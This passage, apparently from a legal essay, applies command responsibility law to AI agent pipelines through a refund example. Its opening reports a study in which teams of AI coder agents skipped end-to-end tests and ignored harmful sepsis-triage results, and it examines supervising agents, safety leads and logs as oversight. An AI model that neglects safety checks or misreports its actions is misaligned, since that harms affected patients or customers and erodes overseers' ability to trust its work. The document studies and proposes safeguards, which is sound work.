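A company might prefer that another AI agent supervise the pipeline, since an agent is faster and cheaper than a clerk. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents look after safety when they work together. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model, and repeated this with five Anthropic models. In the basic team, a project manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, much as an orchestrator does with subagents.

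One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 other patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating just the 27 patients needed to reach the safety target and discharging the other 73 would cost an average of $1,445, which meant the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

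Teams of agents usually made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or from the same team's results on a different task.

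The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. After they accounted for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. For the recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the results do not prove that skipped tests caused the gap.

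They also tried to make the teams safer. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team across the five models, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
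| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety specification and shared it with every coder. The safety lead and the shared specification together were the most reliable remedy, although they did not fully close the gap on the recommender. In another experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

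Several more familiar forms of supervision did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues had coders review each other's work, paired each coder with a reviewer, and had the project manager review everything. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, nor did making coders refer their concerns to the project manager.

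These results seriously weaken the claim that a supervising agent alone is a sufficient measure. The basic team already had a supervisor, the project manager, and giving it more to review or decide was not enough. A retailer could not show reasonable effort just by pointing to an orchestrator that oversees the subagents. The retailer would need to show that some agent or person was required to check the combined result and had the power to correct it.

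That power is harder to arrange across companies. The safety lead in the experiments could edit anything, but a payments firm is unlikely to let a retailer's agent rewrite its payment software. The retailer's supervising agent could at least have authority to hold refunds and halt the run. The experiments also involved only cooperative agents running on one developer's models. Their benchmark for success was a single agent, which can also make bad decisions.

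Under the Bemba majority's test, the retailer could still reasonably rely on a supervising agent if it had good grounds to expect the agent to work. It might get those grounds by planting wrong card numbers in a test of the complete pipeline and counting how many the agent stopped. If the agent stopped 95 out of 100, the retailer might reasonably rely on it for £10 refunds, but a clerk should still check £5,000 payments before they go out.

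## Causation and the record of what each agent did

A retailer may fail to correct a fault that it knew about and could have fixed, but a particular customer might have lost the refund even if the retailer had acted. Courts disagree about whether command responsibility requires proof that the superior's failure caused the crime. The Yugoslav tribunal did not require it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute says the crimes must be "a result of" the failure to exercise control properly, but the International Criminal Court's judges have not agreed on what those words mean.

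### No causal link at the Yugoslav tribunal

The Čelebići trial judges found nothing in earlier cases or treaties that made causation a separate element of command responsibility. Their main argument, reproduced in Case Matrix Network's *International Criminal Law Guidelines* (2016), is that a superior can be guilty of failing to punish a crime, even though that failure came after the crime and so cannot have caused it. For failures to prevent, the judges thought the other elements might already include a causal link, since the subordinates would not have committed the crime if the superior had done his duty.

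The Halilović trial judges went further, arguing that requiring a causal link would practically require the commander's involvement in the crime and so change the nature of the liability. This seems mistaken, because a person's failure to act can affect an event without making them a participant in it. A textbook by Cryer and colleagues, quoted by Case Matrix Network, gives the example of an open window, which lets in the rain but does not change the weather.

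The trial judges in Hadžihasanović presumed that the commander's failure to prevent the crimes was causally linked to them, and left it to him to disprove the link. The ICTY appeal judges held that this was an error of law because command responsibility requires no causal link.

### The dispute over "as a result of"

Article 28 may mean that the *crimes* result from the superior's failure, or only that the superior's *responsibility* does. In a 2009 brief in the Bemba case, Amnesty International argued for the second reading, under which prosecutors need not prove causation. Judge Ozaki, one of Bemba's trial judges, observed that the English, Russian, Arabic and Spanish texts allow either reading, while the French and Chinese seem to favour Amnesty's.

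Another trial judge defended the first reading in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner* (Steiner, 2016). She relied partly on British and Canadian drafts from 1996, which treated the commander as an accomplice in crimes that resulted from a failure of control. She also pointed to Additional Protocol I, which refers to breaches that "result from a failure to act", and argued that criminal law should not hold people responsible for crimes to which they have no personal connection.

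Judges who require causation still have to choose a test for it. Under the most familiar one, but-for causation, the commander's failure counts as a cause only if the crime would not have happened had the commander acted properly. The judges who sent Bemba's case to trial thought this test impractical for omissions, because nobody can know exactly what would have followed, and required only that the omission increased the risk of the crimes. The trial judges agreed that the law did not require but-for causation, but never defined what it did require. They had no need to, because they found that Bemba's case met even the but-for test.

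Steiner proposed an intermediate test, which requires a "high probability" that proper control would have prevented the crime, or at least that the troops would not have committed it in the same manner. On appeal, Monageng and Hofmański adopted her test. They thought a strict but-for test would be met too rarely, because a defendant can almost always imagine some unlikely event that would have led to the crime anyway, and because soldiers make their own decisions.

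Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, who voted to acquit Bemba, rejected any causal requirement in a separate opinion published by the ICC (2018). They repeated the Čelebići argument about punishment and also objected to the increased-risk test, because a commander who does nothing leaves the risk unchanged, and "failing to reduce a risk can hardly be seen as causing" the harm.

The fifth appeal judge, Eboe-Osuji, also voted to acquit but did require causation. He accepted that an omission can be a cause if the person had a specific legal duty to act (ICC, 2018). He cited an English case in which a court convicted a gatekeeper at a railway crossing of manslaughter after he failed to close the gate and a train hit a cart. Eboe-Osuji was inclined to think that a contribution need only be more than negligible. He also endorsed the English judge Lord Hoffmann's point that courts should ask whether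 this defendant caused the harm. They can go wrong by asking *what* caused it, since that question may have several correct answers.

Three of the five appeal judges thought that article 28 requires a causal link, but they disagreed on the verdict and on the test for that link. The judgment left open whether a link is required, so their views are not a ruling.

### How an unpunished wrong contributes to the next one

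Judges who require causation must explain how a failure to punish can cause a crime. The usual answer, which Monageng and Hofmański found convincing, is that failing to punish one crime can help to cause the next. On this ground, the superior would be responsible for the later crimes but not for the first.

Steiner thought that commanders have a general duty to control their troops, which includes setting up a reporting system and checking that it works. In her view, prosecutors who charge only a failure to punish must still show that an earlier breach of this duty led to the crime. Monageng and Hofmański rejected a similar theory that several scholars had proposed. They reasoned that if prosecutors could prove such a breach, they could almost certainly charge a failure to prevent the crime, and the duty to punish would be redundant.

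In their ICC opinion, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison doubted that prosecutors could often prove the link, because it would require showing that the later offenders knew of the first crime, knew that the commander had deliberately let it pass, and gave this significant weight in deciding to commit their own. Eboe-Osuji accepted that the burden was heavy but called it "a very fair price", according to extracts in *Leila Sadat on the Bemba Gombo reversal* (2018). He would even hold a commander responsible for crimes committed after the commander left the post, if they resulted from the earlier failure.

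By analogy, the causal link between a manager's inaction and later harm is easier to prove for software, because an unrepaired fault can recur without any encouragement. On Eboe-Osuji's reasoning, a manager who left a known fault unrepaired and then changed jobs could still have contributed to later errors.

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison's conditions remain relevant to the people behind the agents. Suppose the payments firm's engineers stop testing updates because the retailer has never complained about errors. To blame the retailer's silence for a faulty update, the customer would need evidence that the engineers knew of the earlier errors, knew that the retailer had not complained about them, and stopped testing for that reason.

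### One missed check under each test

Suppose the lookup subagent finds the customer's card number, the orchestrator passes it on, and the payment subagent sends the money. The lookup subagent supplies another customer's card number in 4% of refunds. In a different 2%, the payment subagent changes a digit just before it pays. If the orchestrator compared the card number it received with the one on the original order, it would catch all the lookup errors but none of the later ones. This check would reduce the share of refunds sent to the wrong card number from 6% to 2%.

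The retailer's operations manager knows about the errors and could run the check, but does not. Without it, 60 of 1,000 refunds go to the wrong card. The check would have prevented 40 of these errors, but not the other 20. If a customer can prove only that their refund went to the wrong card, the chance that the check would have prevented the error is 40 in 60, or about 67%.

The table applies each test by analogy and assumes that the manager had effective control and the required knowledge. A handoff is any point where one agent passes an instruction or result to another.

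| Test | No record of the handoffs | Record shows a lookup error | Record shows a digit changed after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, beyond reasonable doubt | Not met | Met | Not met |
| But-for, more likely than not | Met | Met | Not met |
| High probability | Doubtful at 67% | Met | Not met |
| Increased risk | Met, because the risk tripled | Met | Depends on how the court defines the risk |
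| No causal link | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Without a record, the result depends heavily on the standard of proof. An ordinary civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, would find for all 60 customers, even though the missing check made no difference to 20 of them. A criminal court that required but-for causation could not convict over any single refund. The result also depends on how much the missing check raised the error rate. If the rate had risen only from 2% to 3%, there would be a one in three chance that the check would have saved a given refund. The customers would fail the civil but-for test but could still pass the increased-risk test.

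The last column shows a weakness in the increased-risk test. The missing check raised the overall risk of a misdirected refund, but not the risk that the payment subagent would change a digit. A court should ask about the particular risk that led to the harm. Otherwise, the manager would be liable for an error that the check could not have caught. The manager could also be liable for that error if the law requires no causal link, unless the court decides that the check was not a necessary measure against this kind of fault.

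Van den Wyngaert and Morrison's objection also makes the result depend on whether the retailer ever had a working check. If the manager switched one off, the risk rose from 2% to 6%. If the retailer never had one, the risk was 6% all along, and on their argument the manager did not increase it. Customers are in equal danger in both cases, so it makes more sense to compare the actual risk with the risk if the manager had done what the law required. That comparison is also how the railway gatekeeper's omission could count as a cause.

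But-for causation can also let every party escape liability. Suppose the payments firm should have sent an alert about changed digits and didn't, while the retailer had nobody assigned to read alerts. The payments firm can argue that no one would have read its alert, and the retailer can argue that there was no alert to read. Each is right that its compliance alone would have changed nothing. Lord Hoffmann's approach helps because it allows a court to treat both omissions as causes and decide later how to divide the damages.

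### Finding the agent and the step

The customer and the loss are the same in the first two columns of the table, but the customer's case goes from 67% to nearly certain if someone can trace the error. Pipelines can produce long logs, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the error.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, an early attempt to trace failures to the agent responsible. The researchers collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Newer models have long overtaken the ones tested, so these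 figures are a poor guide to what current tools can do.

The benchmark's definition of responsibility has dated less. The annotators looked for a decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This but-for test has the usual difficulty that someone must judge what would have happened after the correction. It also singles out one step even if two errors contributed.

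A more serious limit is that such tools look for an agent's errors, while command responsibility concerns a superior's failure to act. In the refund example, a perfect tool would identify the lookup subagent. It would not report that the operations manager had left the check off unless the log included the pipeline's settings and the tool had information that there should have been a check. The team experiments by Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues came closer to detecting omissions, because a model looked for tests that no agent had run.

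### From the faulty agent to the liable company

Even if a tool correctly reports that the payment subagent sent the money to the wrong card, any of four companies could have made the mistake. The payments firm may have released an update that drops a digit. The developer's model may have altered the number despite clear instructions. The orchestrator may have passed on a wrong number that looked valid, or the retailer's staff may have told the pipeline to use the customer's most recent card, which belonged to somebody else.

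Burgess (2026) proposes the Downstream Principle for such cases in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*. Under this principle, an agent that receives an instruction or a result is responsible for accepting it, because it can refuse, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. In the refund pipeline, the payments firm would therefore be responsible, even if the wrong number came from the orchestrator.

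The principle is a useful reminder to ask who could have refused, but it is too simple as a rule of liability, because an agent that could have refused may have had no reason to. For example, a payment subagent that receives a valid card number may be unable to tell that it belongs to another customer. The principle is also nearly the opposite of command responsibility, which places liability further up the chain, on whoever had authority and failed to use it. Burgess concedes that investigators would be "fortunate to find a single culprit" and would more likely have to settle on a compromise between several agents.

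### What a usable record contains

To get from a misdirected refund to a company, an investigator needs the same few facts at every handoff.

| Entry | What it helps to prove | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent and version acted, and which agent created it | The payment subagent, in the version released on Tuesday |
| Instruction | Whether the error was already there when the task arrived | The card number and amount the orchestrator sent |
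| Permission | Who allowed the action, and within what limits | The retailer's authority for refunds up to £200 |
| Output | Whether this agent introduced the error | The card number the subagent actually used |
| Supplier | Which company to ask for documents or sue | The payments firm |

In the refund example, comparing the instruction with the output shows which of the two kinds of error occurred. The check would have caught a number that was already wrong when it reached the payment subagent, but it would have made no difference if the subagent received the right number and paid the wrong amount.

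A claim against a superior needs a record of what people did, in addition to the agents' handoff log. This record should show who changed the pipeline's settings, who received each alert and what they did about it. Without it, there may be no evidence that any manager failed to act, even if the handoff log shows exactly how the error occurred.

### Proposals for logging, identity and registration

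Srinivasan argues that agents' dealings with one another are mostly unlogged, which makes it nearly impossible for a customer to prove what caused the harm and leaves the court with no basis for dividing fault. She proposes that regulators require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, the instructions it received, its output and the company that built it. She also wants agents to have a standard form of identity that others can verify, because even a complete log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent "payment-agent-7" is. Her list does not include the agent's permissions. These show who had the power to limit the agent, so they matter more for command responsibility than for an ordinary claim against whoever built it.

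Some of the technical work is under way. Srinivasan reports that the US standards agency, NIST, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity and authentication as a core research priority. A NIST concept paper discusses how to adapt existing identity standards to systems with several agents. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software logs, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and their use of tools. But common formats do not oblige anyone to keep a log, and Srinivasan thinks a legal requirement is still needed.

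*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more ambitious system, a registry that ties every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. Existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The proposal's definition of an AI agent includes agents created by other agents, including copies of themselves. Without this coverage, an orchestrator could hand a task to a new, unregistered subagent.

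Registering each of these subagents separately could be cumbersome if they exist for only a few seconds. It would be simpler to give each new subagent its parent's registration plus its own number, so that whoever is responsible for the parent is also responsible for the subagent. Agents that never join the registry are a harder problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework as a limitation and testing the system in practice as an open question. Compulsory logging seems a better first step than a registry, because companies can start with the agents they already use.

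### Privacy, cost and tampering

A full record of a refund could contain the customer's name, card number and complaint, and three or four companies might hold copies. An investigator trying to find where a card number changed needs to know only whether two entries match, not the number itself. Each company could store a code calculated from the number with a shared secret key, so that the same number always gives the same code. If the code were calculated without a key, a computer could recover the number by trying every possible card number, because there are few enough of them. Free-text complaints are harder to disguise, so companies should probably delete them sooner.

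Storing text is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. If a retailer handles 10,000 refunds a day, with six handoffs each and five kilobytes per entry, it produces about 300 megabytes a day, or 110 gigabytes a year. Getting several companies to use the same format, and to hand over their entries after an incident, will probably be harder. A payments firm may regard its subagent's standing instructions as a trade secret. It could keep them in its own files, log only which version was in use, and produce the text if a court orders it.

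Tampering is a greater worry, because the company that holds the log may be the one at fault. One common protection is to include in each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that a later change breaks the sequence. This only works if someone outside the company holds a recent copy of the code, since otherwise the company could recalculate the whole sequence. It also does not stop the company from writing a false entry. To help detect false entries, the sender and the receiver should each record the handoff separately, so that an investigator can compare the two records. The surrounding software should write the entries rather than the agent, whose account of its actions may be wrong.

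Companies might still prefer to keep no record, particularly since logs can prove what their managers knew. A civil court or legislature could respond by shifting the burden of proof. If the retailer could reasonably have recorded the handoffs and did not, it would have to show that the missing check made no difference. This resembles the presumption that the appeal judges struck down in Hadžihasanović, but making a company pay compensation based on a presumption is much less troubling than convicting a person on one. The burden should fall only on a company that could have kept the record, and not on a small shop whose payments firm refuses to share its logs, since that shop is in much the same position as the customer.

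## Company managers as superiors, in criminal and civil courts

Courts have treated people who run businesses as superiors since the years after the Second World War, when managers of the Roechling steelworks were tried for the abuse of forced labourers. International judges have since convicted the director of a tea factory, and American juries have decided claims for damages under the same doctrine. These cases are the closest existing law to a claim against an executive whose company runs AI agents, although the subordinates in all of them were people.

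### The director of the Gisovu tea factory

Alfred Musema ran the state-owned Gisovu Tea Factory in western Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. Between April and June, thousands of Tutsi sought refuge in the surrounding hills, where armed groups repeatedly attacked them. According to the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda's *Legal Findings*, the attackers included factory workers, some in blue uniforms with the factory's name on the back, who arrived in the factory's pick-up trucks. Musema was there, usually with a rifle, and led several of the attacks.

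The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda found that he controlled these workers because he had the ordinary powers of a manager. He could hire and dismiss staff without consulting the local authorities, so he could have dismissed, or threatened to dismiss, anyone who took part in the killings. He could also have tried to stop the workers from using the factory's vehicles and uniforms.

Witnesses said that the factory's jobs, clinics and schools made Musema, its director, a powerful man in a poor region. The judges accepted that villagers and plantation workers saw him as a figure of authority, but not that he controlled them. They also refused to hold him liable as a superior for a rape by four men during one attack, because the prosecutors had neither alleged nor proved that the men were his subordinates.

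The International Crimes Database's *Alfred Musema v. The Prosecutor* records that the trial judges sentenced Musema to life imprisonment in January 2000 for genocide and crimes against humanity. In 2001, the appeal judges overturned his separate conviction for rape but upheld the sentence.

The Musema case is good authority that a company director can be the superior of the company's employees, but much weaker authority on directors who are not at the scene of the crimes. Musema was there, so the judges easily found that he knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and he was guilty of taking part in them anyway.

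The judges found that Musema had legal authority over workers on the premises and while they were doing their jobs elsewhere. Killing refugees was not part of their jobs at the tea factory, and the judges' findings on the attacks do not explain how the workers still came under that authority. The most likely link is the trucks and uniforms, which Musema could have tried to withhold whatever the workers were doing. Similarly, a retailer can withdraw a subagent's access to the retailer's refund account whatever the subagent is doing.

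### Civilian managers whose control was in doubt

Other civilians in charge of institutions were not held liable as superiors. Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator had effective authority and control over the subordinates* includes the case of Gérard Ntakirutimana, who managed a hospital in Rwanda. There was some evidence that he had taken charge of the hospital and played a prominent part in attacks, but the judges did not find that he had effective control over anyone.

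Hormisdas Nsengimana, the rector of a Rwandan school, had clearer powers. He could reprimand employees and suspend a contract worker, although dismissal needed approval from the education ministry. He had also suspended five students after staff found machetes under their mattresses. The judges accepted that he had legal authority over the employees, but held that the prosecutors had not proved he had effective control over the employees or the students.

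In 2002, the appeal judges in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, a Rwandan mayor, held that a civilian superior's control can be of any kind, as long as it is effective. They found that the trial judges had been wrong to look for signs of a military-style command.

In the Aleksovski case, trial judges at the Yugoslav tribunal made the test even easier for prosecutors to meet. They held that a civilian need not be able to punish anyone personally, as long as the civilian's position carried a duty to report crimes and the reports were likely to lead to an investigation or disciplinary action. On that view, an operations manager who cannot change the refund pipeline might have effective control if the company's engineers regularly suspend it in response to the manager's fault reports. The Halilović appeal judges later gave little weight to a power to suggest proceedings, so a court would probably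 want good evidence that the engineers act on the reports.

### Two verdicts against the same generals

In the United States, victims have brought civil claims based on command responsibility under two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over claims by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows claims for torture and unlawful killing against an individual who acted with the authority of a foreign state. The 1991 Act does not mention command responsibility, but a Senate report on it stated that "anyone with higher authority who authorized, tolerated or knowingly ignored those acts" would be liable.

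The first important test arose from killings in El Salvador. In December 1980, five members of the National Guard abducted, tortured and murdered three American nuns and a lay missionary. Representatives of the women's estates later sued two generals who had retired to Florida, former Guard director Carlos Eugenio Vides Casanova and former defence minister José Guillermo García. The generals admitted knowing about a pattern of abuses but said they could not control their troops.

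The trial judge told the jury that the plaintiffs had to prove "effective command", which he defined as both legal authority and the practical ability to control the troops. They also had to prove that the generals knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. In 2000 the jury found for the generals.

On appeal, the plaintiffs argued that the generals should have had to prove that they lacked control. In *Ford v. Garcia* (2002), Judge Kravitch distinguished between having to produce some evidence on a point and having to persuade the jury of it. She read the Čelebići presumption as requiring a general with formal authority only to produce evidence, which leaves the plaintiff to persuade the jury. The appeal court did not finally decide the issue, because the plaintiffs had not objected at trial and the judges therefore looked only for an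 obvious error. They found none.

Judge Barkett agreed with the result but noted that the definition of "effective command" wrongly excluded superiors without an official appointment. She also thought the generals' real defence was about the measures they took, since they had conceded that the troops were under their command. Part of that defence was that a Salvadoran court had convicted the five guardsmen.

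At the plaintiffs' suggestion, the judge told the jury that commanders cannot be excused if their own actions caused, or significantly contributed to, their lack of control. Under this instruction, a retailer that disabled its own stop function could not rely on being unable to stop the payment subagent. The instruction goes further than the Yugoslav tribunal's cases on lost control, but it is weak authority because nobody challenged it on appeal and the jury found for the defendants anyway.

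The jury also had to decide whether the women's injuries were a direct or reasonably foreseeable consequence of the generals' failures. The plaintiffs argued on appeal that command responsibility requires no such link, as another federal appeals court had held in a case about the Philippine ruler Ferdinand Marcos. Kravitch declined to consider this argument because the plaintiffs had helped write the jury instruction that required the link.

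In 2002, in *Romagoza Arce v. Garcia*, a different Florida jury ordered the same two generals to pay $54.6 million to three Salvadoran refugees who said that military personnel had tortured them. The appeals court threw out the award in February 2005, ruling that the refugees had sued too late, but withdrew that opinion in August and reinstated the award in January 2006. According to JURIST's *Reinstatement of $54.6 million verdict against Salvadoran generals [11th Circuit]* (2006), the judges accepted that extraordinary circumstances had prevented the refugees from suing earlier.

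The generals held the same senior positions in the same army in both cases, but the verdicts were opposite. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure why. The guardsmen's conviction may have helped the generals in the first case, but it was not evidence that anyone had been punished for torturing the refugees.

### Drummond and the paramilitaries in Colombia

In *Doe v. Drummond*, the heirs of more than a hundred Colombians killed by paramilitaries sued Drummond, a private coal company based in Alabama, along with its Colombian subsidiary and several senior officers. Drummond had mines in Colombia during the country's armed conflict. According to Justia's *Jane Doe, et al. v. Drummond Company, Inc., et al* (2015), the heirs alleged that the company had engaged the AUC, a paramilitary organisation, to eliminate suspected guerrillas around its operations.

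The companies could not be liable under the 1991 Act, because the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that "individual" in the Act means a human being. The Alien Tort Statute claims failed because they concerned events abroad. The remaining claims were those under the 1991 Act against James Tracy, Drummond's president, and Augusto Jiménez, who headed the Colombian business.

In *Doe v. Drummond*, the Eleventh Circuit held that corporate officers can be liable under command responsibility, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Green's Brief Cited by Eleventh Circuit in Doe v. Drummond* (2015). But the court ruled for both officers without a trial. It found "no evidence" that one of them, Tracy, knew that paramilitaries were murdering civilians along the railway lines or that Drummond was allegedly paying them, Courthouse News reports.

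Besides proving knowledge, the heirs would have had to show that the gunmen were the officers' subordinates. Payment alone would not prove this, just as the Bosnian army's use of the El Mujahedin detachment did not prove that the army controlled it.

### What the Cisco ruling leaves open

In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made claims of this kind much harder to bring. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government suppresses, alleged that the technology company Cisco had built surveillance tools that helped officials find and torture them. Six justices held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. They left in place only the claims for three historical wrongs: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Eight of the nine justices also agreed that the 1991 Act does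 not cover people who aid and abet torture.

Command responsibility under the 1991 Act probably survives. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that "all agree" the Act covers it, citing Cisco's own brief. The U.S. government (2026) had also accepted this in its brief, arguing that a superior responsible for an underling's conduct "is not merely an aider and abettor". Both called the doctrine vicarious liability, which is misleading because Sotomayor also listed the superior's knowledge and failure to act as requirements.

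But no other justice joined that part of the dissent, and the majority mentioned only people who order torture. It also read the Act as requiring a causal connection between the torturer and the victim. A future defendant could argue that a superior who merely failed to act lacks that connection. The Supreme Court has therefore not settled the issue, although the lower courts' rulings in favour of command responsibility still stand.

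The ruling helps companies that supply technology more than it helps superiors. Cisco was accused of assisting someone else's crimes, and a developer whose AI model helped foreign police torture people would be in a similar position. The developer's executives could still be liable as superiors if the torturers were their subordinates, but a customer's staff rarely would be.

### The responsible corporate officer

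American law has its own rule for executives, which is stricter in some ways than command responsibility. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded, and a jury convicted him of a misdemeanour, although it could not agree on whether the company was guilty. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich*. Justice Frankfurter wrote that food and drug law puts the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if that person is unaware of any wrongdoing. Justices Murphy and Rutledge dissented, as they did three years later in the Yamashita case.

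*United States v. Park* (1975) explained the rule more fully. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him, but they still found signs of rodents when they returned two months later. Park said he had asked his staff, who told him the manager in charge was dealing with the problem. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

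The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to do either has a defence. Park's reliance on his staff did not excuse him, partly because inspectors had already warned him about similar conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse, which gave him notice that his system of delegation was not working.

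The penalties can be heavier than Park's. In 2016 a federal appeal court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak. But the rule applies only under certain statutes, mainly those on food, drugs and pollution, so it would not cover an ordinary misdirected refund.

The rule is relevant to AI agents because the violation in Park's case was the state of a warehouse, so prosecutors did not need to find an employee with a guilty mind. Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI agent schedule its pest control, the agent cancels visits to save money, and rats get into the food. The chain's president could face the same charge as Park, and the court would not have to decide whether software can be a subordinate. No court appears to have decided such a case, but the existing rule would need little change to cover one.

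### Oversight duties in Delaware

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the business. The duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, and the state's supreme court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, the claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

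A claim that directors failed to oversee their company is hard to prove but not impossible. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell to proceed after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report safety problems to it. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that senior officers have similar duties within their own areas of responsibility.

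The second kind of breach resembles the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, because both require that a person consciously ignored a problem. The first kind has no counterpart at the Yugoslav tribunal, whose judges refused to treat the lack of a monitoring system as a crime in itself. But directors owe these duties to the company, so if shareholders bring a successful claim on its behalf, the damages go to the company. The people who ate the ice cream would have to bring a separate claim.

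Petrin argues in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that oversight of AI should draw on what courts decide in claims by outsiders. If customers win a lawsuit over an AI system, the company's directors should take it as a warning and pay closer attention. He also notes that judges have so far said almost nothing specific about directors' duties over AI. A general standard that let directors wait for a successful lawsuit would be too lenient, since a case can take years, while a retailer's own complaint records may reveal the fault in a week.

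| Rule | Who is liable | To whom | What they must know | What excuses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility at the Rwanda tribunal | A superior, including a civilian manager | The public, through prosecution | Knew or had reason to know of the crimes | Lack of effective control, or having taken necessary and reasonable measures |
| Command responsibility under the 1991 Act | An individual superior, but not a company | Victims or their families | Knew or should have known | The same |
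| Responsible corporate officer | An officer with authority to prevent or correct the violation | The public, through prosecution | Nothing about the violation | Having been powerless to prevent or correct it |
| Delaware oversight duty | Directors, and officers within their own areas | The company | That they were failing in their duty | A good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to warnings |

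### An executive whose company runs AI agents

The precedents give reasonable support for treating an executive as the superior of the staff who run a pipeline. The retailer's operations manager can give its engineers instructions, remove them from the project and withdraw their access, much as Musema could dismiss workers and withhold trucks. If the engineers knowingly used the pipeline to commit a crime the doctrine covers, a manager who learned of it and did nothing could be liable under existing law.

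The support is much weaker when software replaces the staff. Suppose the retailer replaces its 40 refund clerks with a pipeline and two engineers. Each clerk was a subordinate of the manager and could do wrong. If the payment subagent sends money to strangers and neither engineer is at fault, no human subordinate has done wrong. None of the command responsibility cases extends to that situation. Even if a court accepted the subagent as a subordinate, the 1991 Act would not apply, because a misdirected refund is neither torture nor an unlawful killing.

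Park's case is a better model for a legislature that wants executives to answer for their companies' AI agents. The law would name a specific violation, such as letting an agent make payments with no working way to stop it, and penalise officers who had the authority to correct the violation and failed to. Their liability would be the same whether clerks or software did the work. Such a law should probably require that an officer had notice of the problem before imposing more than a small fine, because an officer can have authority over hundreds of agents without any sign that one is faulty.

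The customer would still have no refund, since a fine goes to the state. Petrin argues for placing duties directly on the company and judging it by its organisation and safeguards rather than by any one person's state of mind. That would be more useful to the customer, who could then claim against the company without finding a guilty manager. But the refund pipeline involves four companies, each with its own organisation and safeguards, so the customer would still have to work out which one to sue.

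## Dividing responsibility among several companies

A customer harmed by a chain of AI agents may be able to hold more than one company responsible. Under command responsibility law, several superiors can be liable for the same wrong, because effective control need not be exclusive. Buchan and Tsagourias take this rule from the trial judgment in Bemba, which distinguished effective control from "unity of command", the military principle of putting each force under a single commander. Even in an army that follows this principle, several people may each be able to prevent a crime.

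However, the same judges treated someone else's *exclusive* authority as a sign that the accused lacked control. In the refund pipeline, the retailer can withdraw the payment subagent's access to its account, and the payments firm can correct the subagent's software. If both companies had warning of a fault, neither could defend itself by showing that the other could have acted. But if the retailer could do nothing except email the payments firm, only the payments firm could be held responsible.

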